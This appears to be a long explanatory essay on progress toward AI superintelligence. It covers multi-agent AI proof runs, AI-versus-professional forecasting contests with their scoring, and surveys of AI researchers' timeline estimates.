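Human groups gain from working in parallel and from having members who know different things. *From AGI to ASI* treats it as an open question how far identical models can benefit in the same way, even when each starts from different instructions. OpenAI's researchers seem to have taken the problem seriously, since they gave groups of agents different versions of the question and urged them to try different methods.

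Mistakes can also spread when one agent persuades its neighbours of a false claim and they persuade theirs. In mathematics, a proof checker can stop this early. In biology, a plausible but false idea about what an enzyme does could spread through the whole group, because the agents can't test it without an experiment.

Neither company has reported repeating its run with fewer agents. OpenAI might have needed all 10,000, or 500 might have been enough. The model also improved during the run, and the researchers added the Euler solution, so we can't tell how much the group's size contributed apart from these other factors.

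### Many searchers and a reliable checker

A very simple program could find proofs with no intelligence at all by writing out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and sending each to a proof checker. Given unlimited time, it would find a proof of every theorem that has one. But with an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about 10^1477 strings of length 1,000. Splitting the work among 10,000 copies of the program would still leave each with about 10^1473 strings.

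Scale alone therefore can't explain the agents' success. They found a long proof after writing 130 billion tokens, a minute fraction of what blind search would require, so their guesses must have been extremely good. *From AGI to ASI* makes the same point about chess and nearly every other realistic problem, where the breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently. The individual agents were also unusually capable, because they ran on a model better than any that the public could use.

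The checker matters because large groups produce large numbers of wrong answers. Suppose 10,000 agents each propose a solution and only one is right. A perfect checker would accept only that one. A checker that accepts 1% of wrong solutions would accept it along with about 100 wrong ones, so each accepted solution would have only about a 1% chance of being right. Adding agents of the same quality would not improve this ratio.

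The two runs differed, roughly, in how easily their results could be checked. Lean could check the whole Navier–Stokes proof in hours. The DNA search's findings went to a second agent for review, then to human readers, then to a laboratory, and its main question was still open at the end. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* observes that most recent AI discoveries have been in fields where checking is fast.

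A group can be superintelligent even if its ability depends on having many members. Human research fields depend on this too, and Google DeepMind's standard allows an ASI to consist of millions of copies. *From AGI to ASI* argues that if people could run millions or billions of human-level AGIs, each much faster than today's systems, it would be hard to deny that the result was an ASI. This is persuasive if each member is an AGI, but if every copy has the same serious weakness, the group may well have it too.

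The Navier–Stokes run is small by that standard. At most 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, which makes at most 880,000 agent-hours. That many hours is about 420 years of full-time human work, compared with 200,000 years for Google DeepMind's hypothetical experts. The comparison is rough, because an hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or less than an hour of a mathematician's.

Runs of this kind will probably become much cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold each year. If that continued for ten years, a $5 million run would cost about $5.

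### How much of mathematics?

By the end of 2026 there were a great many AI proofs, which made them harder to attribute to luck than a single success. According to Anthropic, AI agents were solving several Erdős problems a month. These are questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and some had been open for decades. Quanta Magazine reported in September that since the start of the summer people had used language models to prove results in many areas of mathematics, often with formal proofs in Lean.

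The recent results include proofs as well as refutations, so AI's successes are not limited to finding counterexamples, where a search has to succeed only once. *From AGI to ASI* lists a proof, written in Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers, and candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how long some problems must take to solve.

Other evidence points to breadth. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 AI-generated papers with more than 372 full or partial proofs, about 300 of them formally verified. Each proof took about three hours of computing. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, wrote that the release included solutions to every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public.

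The value of all this is harder to measure. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from a nonprofit that evaluates AI, calls counting solved problems from existing lists a crude method, though it does prevent anyone from choosing the problems after seeing which ones AI can solve. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that mathematical results differ greatly in significance, so Epoch AI sorts its set of open problems into tiers.

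Even a system that solved every listed open problem would not have shown that it could think of good new ones, which is also part of mathematicians' work. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that mathematicians come up with new conjectures while struggling with old ones, and may do so less if machines supply the answers.

Even complete success in mathematics would not show that AI was superintelligent in the usual sense. Unlike most subjects, mathematics has exact questions and proofs that can be checked without a laboratory. Defector puts fields on a scale from deductive to inductive, with theoretical computer science next to mathematics and experimental sciences much further away. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That was one attempt, and small compared with the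 Navier–Stokes run, but even a brilliant theory of gravity would have to be tested by experiment. Negotiation, teaching and government have no quick test of success either.

### Weyl's claim that superintelligence is ancient

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argued in a November 2025 talk that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. Corporations, democracies, religions and cultures can all do things that no person can do alone, so he thinks people are wrong to look for superintelligence only in machines.

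Weyl's examples concern how groups use information. Under Japan's post-war Kaizen system, factories told workers selected facts about the wider production process, which they used to improve their own part of it. Weyl also stresses common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", each person can see that the emperor is naked, but they can't act on it together until a child laughs.

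Weyl concludes that AI should extend such relationships between people. He argues that a system cut off from people becomes dangerous because it lacks the feedback that keeps it stable, and less useful because it plays no part in what they do. Both September runs partly support him. People redirected the Navier–Stokes agents when the Euler result came in, and ART would still be only a pattern in a database if nobody had taken it to a laboratory.

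Whether societies are superintelligent depends on what they are compared with. A large company is certainly better than any individual at designing an airliner. But under Google DeepMind's standard, a machine must outperform large groups of experts, so the abilities of human organisations are the level to exceed. If we called those organisations superintelligent, a machine that met the standard would be just as remarkable, but we would need another word for it.

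Human groups also have limits that AI groups may not share. A society can't make 10,000 copies of its best mathematician within a week, or give every copy the same memories. The institutions that Weyl admires took centuries to build, whereas OpenAI assembled its group in days. If groups of AIs keep getting faster and more capable, the long history of companies and governments may be a poor guide to how they will behave.

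### Models as cultural technologies

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans take a related view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They argue that large models are better compared to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies than to intelligent agents, because the models also let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a language model does something similar with an enormous body of text.

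This describes much of what happened in September. The DNA agents searched public databases that scientists had filled over decades. The Navier–Stokes agents relied on a method from two living mathematicians, and the arguments over credit are largely about how much of other people's knowledge the models had absorbed.

But depending on other people's knowledge doesn't make a system unintelligent. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa also learned most of their mathematics from other people. A library of all their papers would not have produced the missing step, but the agents did. Farrell and his colleagues could reply that markets also produce things no participant knew, such as prices, but a market cannot take an unfamiliar question in plain language and return a proof. A system can be both a cultural technology and a very capable agent, so the argument is more useful for deciding who deserves credit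 than for setting a limit on what AI can do.

### Is only the equipment "super"?

A different objection is that AI has better equipment than people but not a higher kind of intelligence. It thinks faster, remembers more and can run many copies of itself, but it does the same kind of thinking. On this view, a group of 10,000 agents is a well-equipped research team, and calling it "superintelligence" wrongly suggests that it has thoughts no human could ever have.

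This is a fair criticism of some of the grander claims about superintelligence. It is much weaker against the definitions from Good, Bostrom and Google DeepMind, which are about performance. A machine that outperformed the experts only because it had better equipment would still have outperformed them. The comparison with a crane also leaves out the agents' better methods. The agents beat blind search by choosing what to try, which is a large part of what we normally mean by intelligence.

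A stronger version of the objection is that any mind has only a few basic ways to deal with a problem, and that people already have them all. Even if that were true, it would not limit machines much. A computer needs only a handful of basic operations to run every possible program, yet a program that alphabetises names and one that predicts protein shapes have very different abilities.

The objection's best argument is that if people could never understand an answer, even with unlimited time and help, it is unclear why we should call it intelligent. AI's discoveries so far have not been like that. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was at first extremely long. According to Defector, people have since cut the Lean version to 300,000 lines, or 76,000 in its most compressed form, and leading mathematicians are starting to understand the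 argument. Reading the shortest version at a line a minute would take about seven months of full-time work.

However, following an explanation is much easier than finding the answer. Many teenagers learn calculus, but almost none of them could have invented it. A machine could explain all its discoveries clearly and still be far better than people at making them.

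## Forecasting contests between machines and people

Few subjects can be checked as reliably as mathematical proofs, but forecasts about current events come close, because everyone eventually finds out what happened. In a forecasting contest, people and AI systems read the news and submit probabilities for various events before anyone knows the outcomes. The questions cover subjects such as elections, oil prices and epidemics, and the evidence is incomplete and often contradictory. This is one of the fairest tests available for a data-analysing system, partly because the outcomes can't have been in its training data, as those of past events might have been.

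### From a question to a probability

Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs contests for people and bots, has some simple bots of its own that use the basic method. Given a question such as whether the US Federal Reserve will cut interest rates at its next meeting, each bot searches for recent news and passes a summary to a language model. The model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no, and one way it could be yes. Metaculus also instructs the model that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world mostly changes slowly. The model then gives a probability.

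The bot makes five forecasts like this and takes the median. If they were 62%, 68%, 71%, 73% and 90%, the median would be 71%, and the stray 90% would hardly affect it. Repetition reduces random error, but it can't correct a mistake that all five forecasts share, such as one caused by a misleading article.

More elaborate bots split up the research. The bot that won Metaculus's contest in the second quarter of 2025 wrote one report on the "outside view" and another on the "inside view". For the interest-rate question, the first would cover how often the Federal Reserve has cut rates in similar conditions, and the second the latest inflation figures and officials' speeches. Three models then made five forecasts in total.

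One of Metaculus's simple bots came second out of 96 in that contest. In spring 2026 the best of these simple bots came 18th out of 173, so the extra research seems to have become more useful, although the leading bots also ran on newer models.

Bots can also do far more research than people. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen estimates that a language model can do a week of human research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. For another, it checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

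### The logarithmic score

Metaculus scores a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever actually happened. To compare two forecasters, we subtract one score from the other and multiply by 100, which gives:

100 × ln(first forecaster's probability ÷ second forecaster's probability)

Suppose one forecaster gives the rate cut an 80% chance and another gives it 70%. If the cut happens, the first, more confident forecaster wins by 100 × ln(0.8/0.7), or about 13 points. If it doesn't, they gave the actual outcome 20% and 30%, so the first forecaster loses by 100 × ln(0.3/0.2), or about 41 points, which is about three times as much.

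If the true chance is 80%, the first forecaster will win by an average of 0.8 × 13.4 − 0.2 × 40.5, or about 2.6 points. If the true chance is 70%, the second will win by about 2.8. Forecasters therefore do best on average by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* calls a rule with this property "proper". A rule that awarded points equal to the probability given to the actual outcome would not be proper, because someone who believed the chance was 80% would do better on average by saying 100%.

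A forecast of 100% that turns out wrong scores minus infinity, so Metaculus keeps forecasts on yes-or-no questions between 0.1% and 99.9%.

Metaculus's Peer score is the average of these differences between one forecaster and everyone else who answered the question. With only one opponent, it is the formula above, which Metaculus calls the head-to-head score.

### The contests of 2026

AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup that ended on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. No AI had won it before. In the spring Cup, people had taken the top two places and Preseen's AI had come third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Jeffrey Liang built the bot that won in September in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four start-ups that had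 raised more than $15 million between them.

The Cup is a weak test of whether machines forecast better than people. It has only about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, so the winner is probably lucky as well as good. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes such results as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

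Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison, in which ten professional forecasters chosen for their track records answer some of the same questions as the bots. In spring 2026 the two groups had 99 questions in common. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had only the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so a bot couldn't make the team through luck on the shared ones. It then combined each team's forecasts for a question into one, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

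In the summer 2026 contest, the professionals led the bot team by just 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The table gives the bot team's average score in each contest so far, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Contest | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
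| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

The summer interval is an estimate from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. The contest was a statistical tie, but a real lead of several points for either side would also fit the result.

The change since 2025 is large. If the professionals gave the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question a 70% chance, bots that gave it 57% would score −20, while bots that gave it 69.8% would score −0.26.

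Team scores hide some differences between individuals. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Combining forecasts helped the bots, but larger teams weren't always better, as with the groups of agents in mathematics and biology. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, worse than the team of ten bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, because most of its members were weaker forecasters.

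### ForecastBench and the market price

An independent test gave a similar result in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from datasets such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, whose prices or combined forecasts serve as probabilities. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall and ranked slightly above their median forecast on the market questions.

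However, the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to use statistical adjustments to compare answers to different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, and it cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently beat individuals. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

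*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's entries with the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The comparison puts the entries at a slight disadvantage because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days newer than the price in the question set.

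Without access to a market price, the institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. When given the price, they scored 68.1, but they would have scored about 70.9 by submitting it unchanged as their forecast.

The market is also harder to beat than a few individuals, because its price combines many people's judgements. That makes it closer to the large groups of experts in Google DeepMind's standard for superintelligence, though the people in a market don't work together for ten years.

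Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched but did not beat the market's forecasts of Federal Reserve decisions. According to its own explanations, the system relied heavily on market prices. Before the rate cut of September 2025, superforecasters kept their forecast of a cut at 100%, while the market's was in the low 90s. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecast of 100% would have earned about 8 points more than one of 92%, but would have incurred an infinite loss if there had been no cut, so this one success is weak evidence that their certainty was justified.

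### Which people, and which questions?

A tie with ten excellent forecasters is a much stronger result than a tie with the public. But top forecasters already use AI for research, and one at Mantic, another forecasting company, treats his firm's AI like a fellow professional. A tie with people who use AI could therefore understate the bots' lead over people working without it. On the other hand, the bots read news, expert opinion and market prices that people produced.

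Forecasting bots are already far faster and cheaper than human forecasters. A forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while the company FutureSearch offers one in ten minutes for a few dollars. Like Kosmos, the bots have superhuman speed without clearly superhuman judgement, although their judgement compares much better with that of experts than Kosmos's does.

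These contests also test only short-range forecasts. The Cup's questions resolve within about four months, but many important decisions depend on what will happen over several years. A 2015 study found that superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Nobody has had time to run a similar test on today's bots. Even a bot that forecasts very well over four months might be poor at ten-year forecasts, including forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive.

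People write the contest questions, which need clear answers that arrive soon. Good Judgment complains that even ForecastBench's market questions include some that are far from the problems Good Judgment's clients bring, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Contests also do not test whether a bot can notice that an important question is missing. Mantic's co-founder says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models can now write their own questions, but a contest would need some way to judge which ones were worth asking.

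Conditional questions, such as how a party's victory would affect the chance of a stock-market crash, are harder than ordinary ones, such as whether the party will win the next election. They are also often more useful. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year before November 2026, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that in November experts still thought them worse than top superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast may not identify a cause, just as accurate forecasts from hospital records may not show whether a drug damages the kidneys.

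### How large could a superhuman lead be?

Chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be. Nobody can expect to call more than half of fair coin tosses correctly, and at about 15 days ahead, weather forecasts become little better than guesses because small disturbances in the atmosphere grow quickly. For most political and economic questions, nobody knows where the limit is.

We can use the logarithmic score to calculate how far ahead a perfect forecaster could get. A perfect forecaster here is one that doesn't know the future but gives the best probability the available evidence supports.

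| Best possible forecast | People's forecast | Perfect forecaster's average lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 80% | 70% | 2.6 points |
| 80% | 50% | 19 points |
| 99% | 50% | 64 points |

If the professionals are usually within ten percentage points of the best possible forecast, even a perfect machine would lead them by only a few points per question. A lead that small would also be hard to detect. If results varied between questions as much as they did in spring 2026, a contest would need about 190 questions to have an even chance of detecting a true lead of 2.6 points, and about 1,300 for a lead of 1 point.

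Forecasters have even less room to improve on the market when a question is nearly settled. For about half of ForecastBench's market questions, the market price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If the market price for the eventual outcome is 97%, someone who knew the future could improve on it by only 3 percentage points.

If a machine beat a new team of professional forecasters by 20 points over several hundred questions, that would be convincing evidence of superhuman forecasting. Professionals beat the bots by that much in 2025, so the standard is not absurd. But if people already forecast almost as well as is possible, no machine could meet it, however intelligent.

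It would help to look separately at the questions where a bot disagrees most with people. Suppose it gave a 95% chance to each of a hundred events that both the professionals and the market put at 50%, and about 95 of them happened. Luck would be very unlikely to explain that result unless the events were closely connected. The result would also be much closer to insight than agreeing with the experts, particularly if the bot could explain what they had missed.

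Betting profits are weaker evidence of the same ability. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, but Kalshi has a very large number of bettors, and some were bound to be lucky. FutureSearch's AI had made 6% on $100,000 since June, a more ordinary return that a few lucky bets could also explain.

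## Surveys of AI researchers on when machines will surpass people

Most forecasts of superintelligence are for decades ahead, much further than any contest between bots and people has covered. Individuals have predicted dates for it since at least 1965, and some of those dates have passed. Researchers have also run large surveys of AI experts since 2012, but the results depend heavily on who responds and how the question is worded.

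### Four early dates

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. One miss doesn't prove that his estimate was unreasonable, since events with a 51% chance of happening fail to happen nearly half the time.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. Vinge was right about 2005, and 2030 is still ahead. His forecast is easier to meet than one about machines alone, because he would also have counted people closely linked to computers or people with biologically improved brains.

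In his 1998 paper, Bostrom estimated that matching the human brain would take between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. If computer speeds kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, the fastest computers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. His "wild guess" was that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them in software.

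The hardware forecast did well, as IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower figure in 2005. The guess about neuroscience did not do well, and today's language models were not built by copying the brain in any detail. In 2008 Bostrom added that he had only set out the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he thought it had a less than 50% chance of arriving by then.

According to *Technological singularity*, an archived encyclopaedia article, the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil expected a "singularity" around 2045. He thought superhuman AI would appear at about the time the world's computers surpassed its brains.

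The latest dates in these four forecasts were 35, 37, 35 and 40 years after the forecasts were made. Müller and Bostrom (2016) remark in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, regardless of when people make them. This is a reason for suspicion, because later forecasts should usually predict a shorter wait if they are based on evidence.

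### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Earlier polls gave very different answers depending on who was asked. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth project, 41% of those who voted thought machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought machines would never do it. In 2009, 21 people at a conference on AGI gave even odds of a machine passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030 and doing Nobel-level research by 2045.

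In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to 549 people in four groups, and 170 of them (31%) replied. By "high-level machine intelligence" they meant a machine that could do most people's jobs no worse than a typical person does. The table gives each group's median estimate of the year by which there would be a 10%, 50% or 90% chance that such a machine exists.

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
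|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| **All** | **170** | **2022** | **2040** | **2075** |

The sample is the main weakness. About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted, and people who go to a conference on AGI probably think it is possible. Walsh (2017) points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the most-cited authors. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To see whether non-respondents were more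 sceptical, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them to reply, but only three did.

When asked which approaches would contribute most, 48% of respondents chose cognitive science, 40% neural networks and 36% large datasets. Modern language models combine neural networks with large datasets, so the survey was not a good guide to how progress would happen.

### Three surveys by AI Impacts

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its first survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), used a stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring that unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other respondents estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation.

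*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) makes the figures from the three surveys comparable, and the table combines them.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who responded | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| 10% chance for all tasks | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance for all tasks | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance for all occupations | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
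| 50% chance for all occupations | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of surpassing people at all tasks moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years in the 14 months before the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in those 14 months. The 2023 survey covered researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but those from the original two gave answers very similar to everyone else's, so the wider sample doesn't seem to explain the 13-year shift.

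Forecasts for particular tasks, such as folding laundry, changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 forecasts moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year.

Researchers can reasonably revise their forecasts by a lot after surprising news. But if they could predict that they would move to an earlier date again the next year, they should have done so already.

Only 15% of the people who received the 2023 invitation responded, which is normal for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague so that it would not mainly attract people with strong views, and they found no sign of a large bias. Forecasts varied widely with where respondents had studied. In 2016, researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a 50% date 30 years away, compared with 74 years for those who studied in North America. The reason is unknown. In 2023,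 the Asian group's date was 11 years earlier than everyone else's.

### All tasks and all occupations

In the 2023 survey, the 50% dates for all tasks and all occupations are 69 years apart, although the two questions are closely related. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people in 2047, they could also do every job then or soon afterwards, because jobs consist of tasks. A surgeon's job, for example, includes reading scans, making incisions and talking to patients. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not about whether employers would replace anyone.

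Each question went to a different random group, so individual researchers did not necessarily contradict themselves. But random groups of this size should hold similar views, and the same gap of more than sixty years appeared in all three surveys.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the two questions got different answers, but they mention several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may have thought that "occupations" included physical work and "tasks" did not, or may have ignored the instruction about feasibility. Before answering, the occupations group also had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would take over last. Thinking about particular jobs may remind people of difficulties that they would not think of when reading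 "every task".

The inconsistency is even clearer in the answers about AI researchers, whose job can't take longer to automate than all tasks together. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to be able to do every task in 30 years, but to take 109 years to be able to do the job of an AI researcher. Those who had studied in North America gave 74 and 124 years.

The later dates may be more careful, but people may also overrate the difficulty of their own work. In 2023, respondents most often chose "computer and mathematical" occupations as the last jobs to be automated, but these have since turned out to include some of the work that AI does best.

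This gap is much larger than the shift between 2022 and 2023. Someone could accurately quote the same survey to argue that superhuman AI is close, by citing 2047, or remote, by citing 2116.

### A year or a probability

Grace and colleagues also asked about dates in two ways. They gave half the respondents probabilities and asked for years, for example how many years until there is a 50% chance of machines doing every task. They gave the other half years and asked for probabilities, for example the chance of this happening within 20 years.

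Researchers asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability put the 50% point at 17 years, while those asked for the probability within a given number of years put it at 34. A consistent forecaster who sees a 50% chance within 20 years would answer "20 years" to the first question and "50%" to the second. One possible explanation for the gap is that asking about the next 10, 20 and 40 years makes 40 years seem like a normal time to wait. The overall estimate of 24 years, or 2047, weights the two formats equally because nobody knows which is more accurate.

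Each person supplied three points, such as a 10% chance in 8 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 60. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's points, giving a smooth curve that rises from zero towards 100%, and then averaged the curves. The headline date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

This is not the same as taking the middle person's date. Suppose three researchers give the following forecasts.

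| Researcher | 50% date | Chance by 2035 | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 70% | 85% |
| B | 2035 | 50% | 65% |
| C | 2100 | 4% | 7% |
| **Average chance** | | **41%** | **52%** |

The middle of the three dates is 2035, but their average is 2055 because C's is so late. The average chance reaches 50% in about 2039. Müller and Bostrom used the middle date, 2040, but the average of their respondents' dates was 2081. Their form accepted any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers raised the average considerably.

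### The step to superintelligence

Both series of surveys include a question about superintelligence, but respondents did not directly estimate a date. They had to suppose that high-level machine intelligence already existed, then estimate the chance that something far better would follow. Müller and Bostrom described this better system as machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions. AI Impacts described it as AI vastly better than humans at all tasks, which is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence.

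| Respondents | Median chance within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, everyone | 10% | 75% |
| Müller and Bostrom, AGI conferences | 15% | 90% |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors | 5% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023 | 10% | 60% |

In 2023, researchers expected human-level machines 13 years sooner than they had before, but their answers about how quickly machines would then surpass people barely changed.

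It would be a mistake to add 30 years to Müller and Bostrom's 2040 and call 2070 the experts' date for superintelligence. They gave a 50% chance of the first step by 2040 and a 75% chance of the second within 30 years, so the chance of both happening on that schedule is:

0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375

The total chance by 2070 would be somewhat higher, because the first step might come after 2040 and the second might follow quickly. For the most-cited authors, the same calculation gives 25% by 2080. These figures are rough because each is the product of the median answers to two separate questions.

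The starting point, a machine that does every task better than human workers, is already well beyond AGI if AGI means a system about as capable as a person. If "workers" includes the best ones, such a machine would reach the top level of Morris and colleagues' scale, which they call ASI. The 2023 respondents' date for superintelligence is 2047 on that definition and later on Bostrom's, which requires a mind that greatly exceeds people.

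AI Impacts also asked about a version of Good's intelligence explosion argument in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

### The surveys of 2025 and 2026

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. Grace wrote in a July 2025 reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the results should be out soon, but AI Impacts had not listed them on its blog by January 2026.

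The best recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, people in the industry, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

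The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, and there is a 20% chance that it doesn't. Including that chance, the probability of AGI is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, by 2065. It therefore reaches 50% around 2057. The wording may push that date later still, because a panel could take years to agree that AGI has arrived.

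According to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), 421 people responded to a survey of AI progress that was open from November 2024 to January 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030. That is 20 years earlier than LEAP's date, even though the standard is stricter, so most of the difference must come from who answered, not from the definitions. People who choose to forecast AI benchmarks may know more about AI than the average economist, but they may also have taken an interest because they already expected rapid progress.

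LEAP asked experts what share of its panel would eventually choose each of three scenarios for 2030 as the best match. The institute first reported the answers as probabilities, saying that experts gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress, in which AI would compress years of research into days. But the answer would also be 23% if every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", even if none of them thought rapid progress was likely. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed this out in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

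Opinions in LEAP have changed less than we might expect from the 2023 survey. The institute asked in summer 2025, and again nine months later, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

### How the forecasts have done

Many of the researchers' shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In 2016, they expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and chatbots could do this by 2023. They expected AI to translate as well as an untrained bilingual person by 2024, which was about right. Researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2022 in one survey and by 2025 in another. Both dates have passed without it, as should happen with nine out of ten forecasts made at 10%.

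The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament on existential risks. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems achieved this in July 2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had come due by then.

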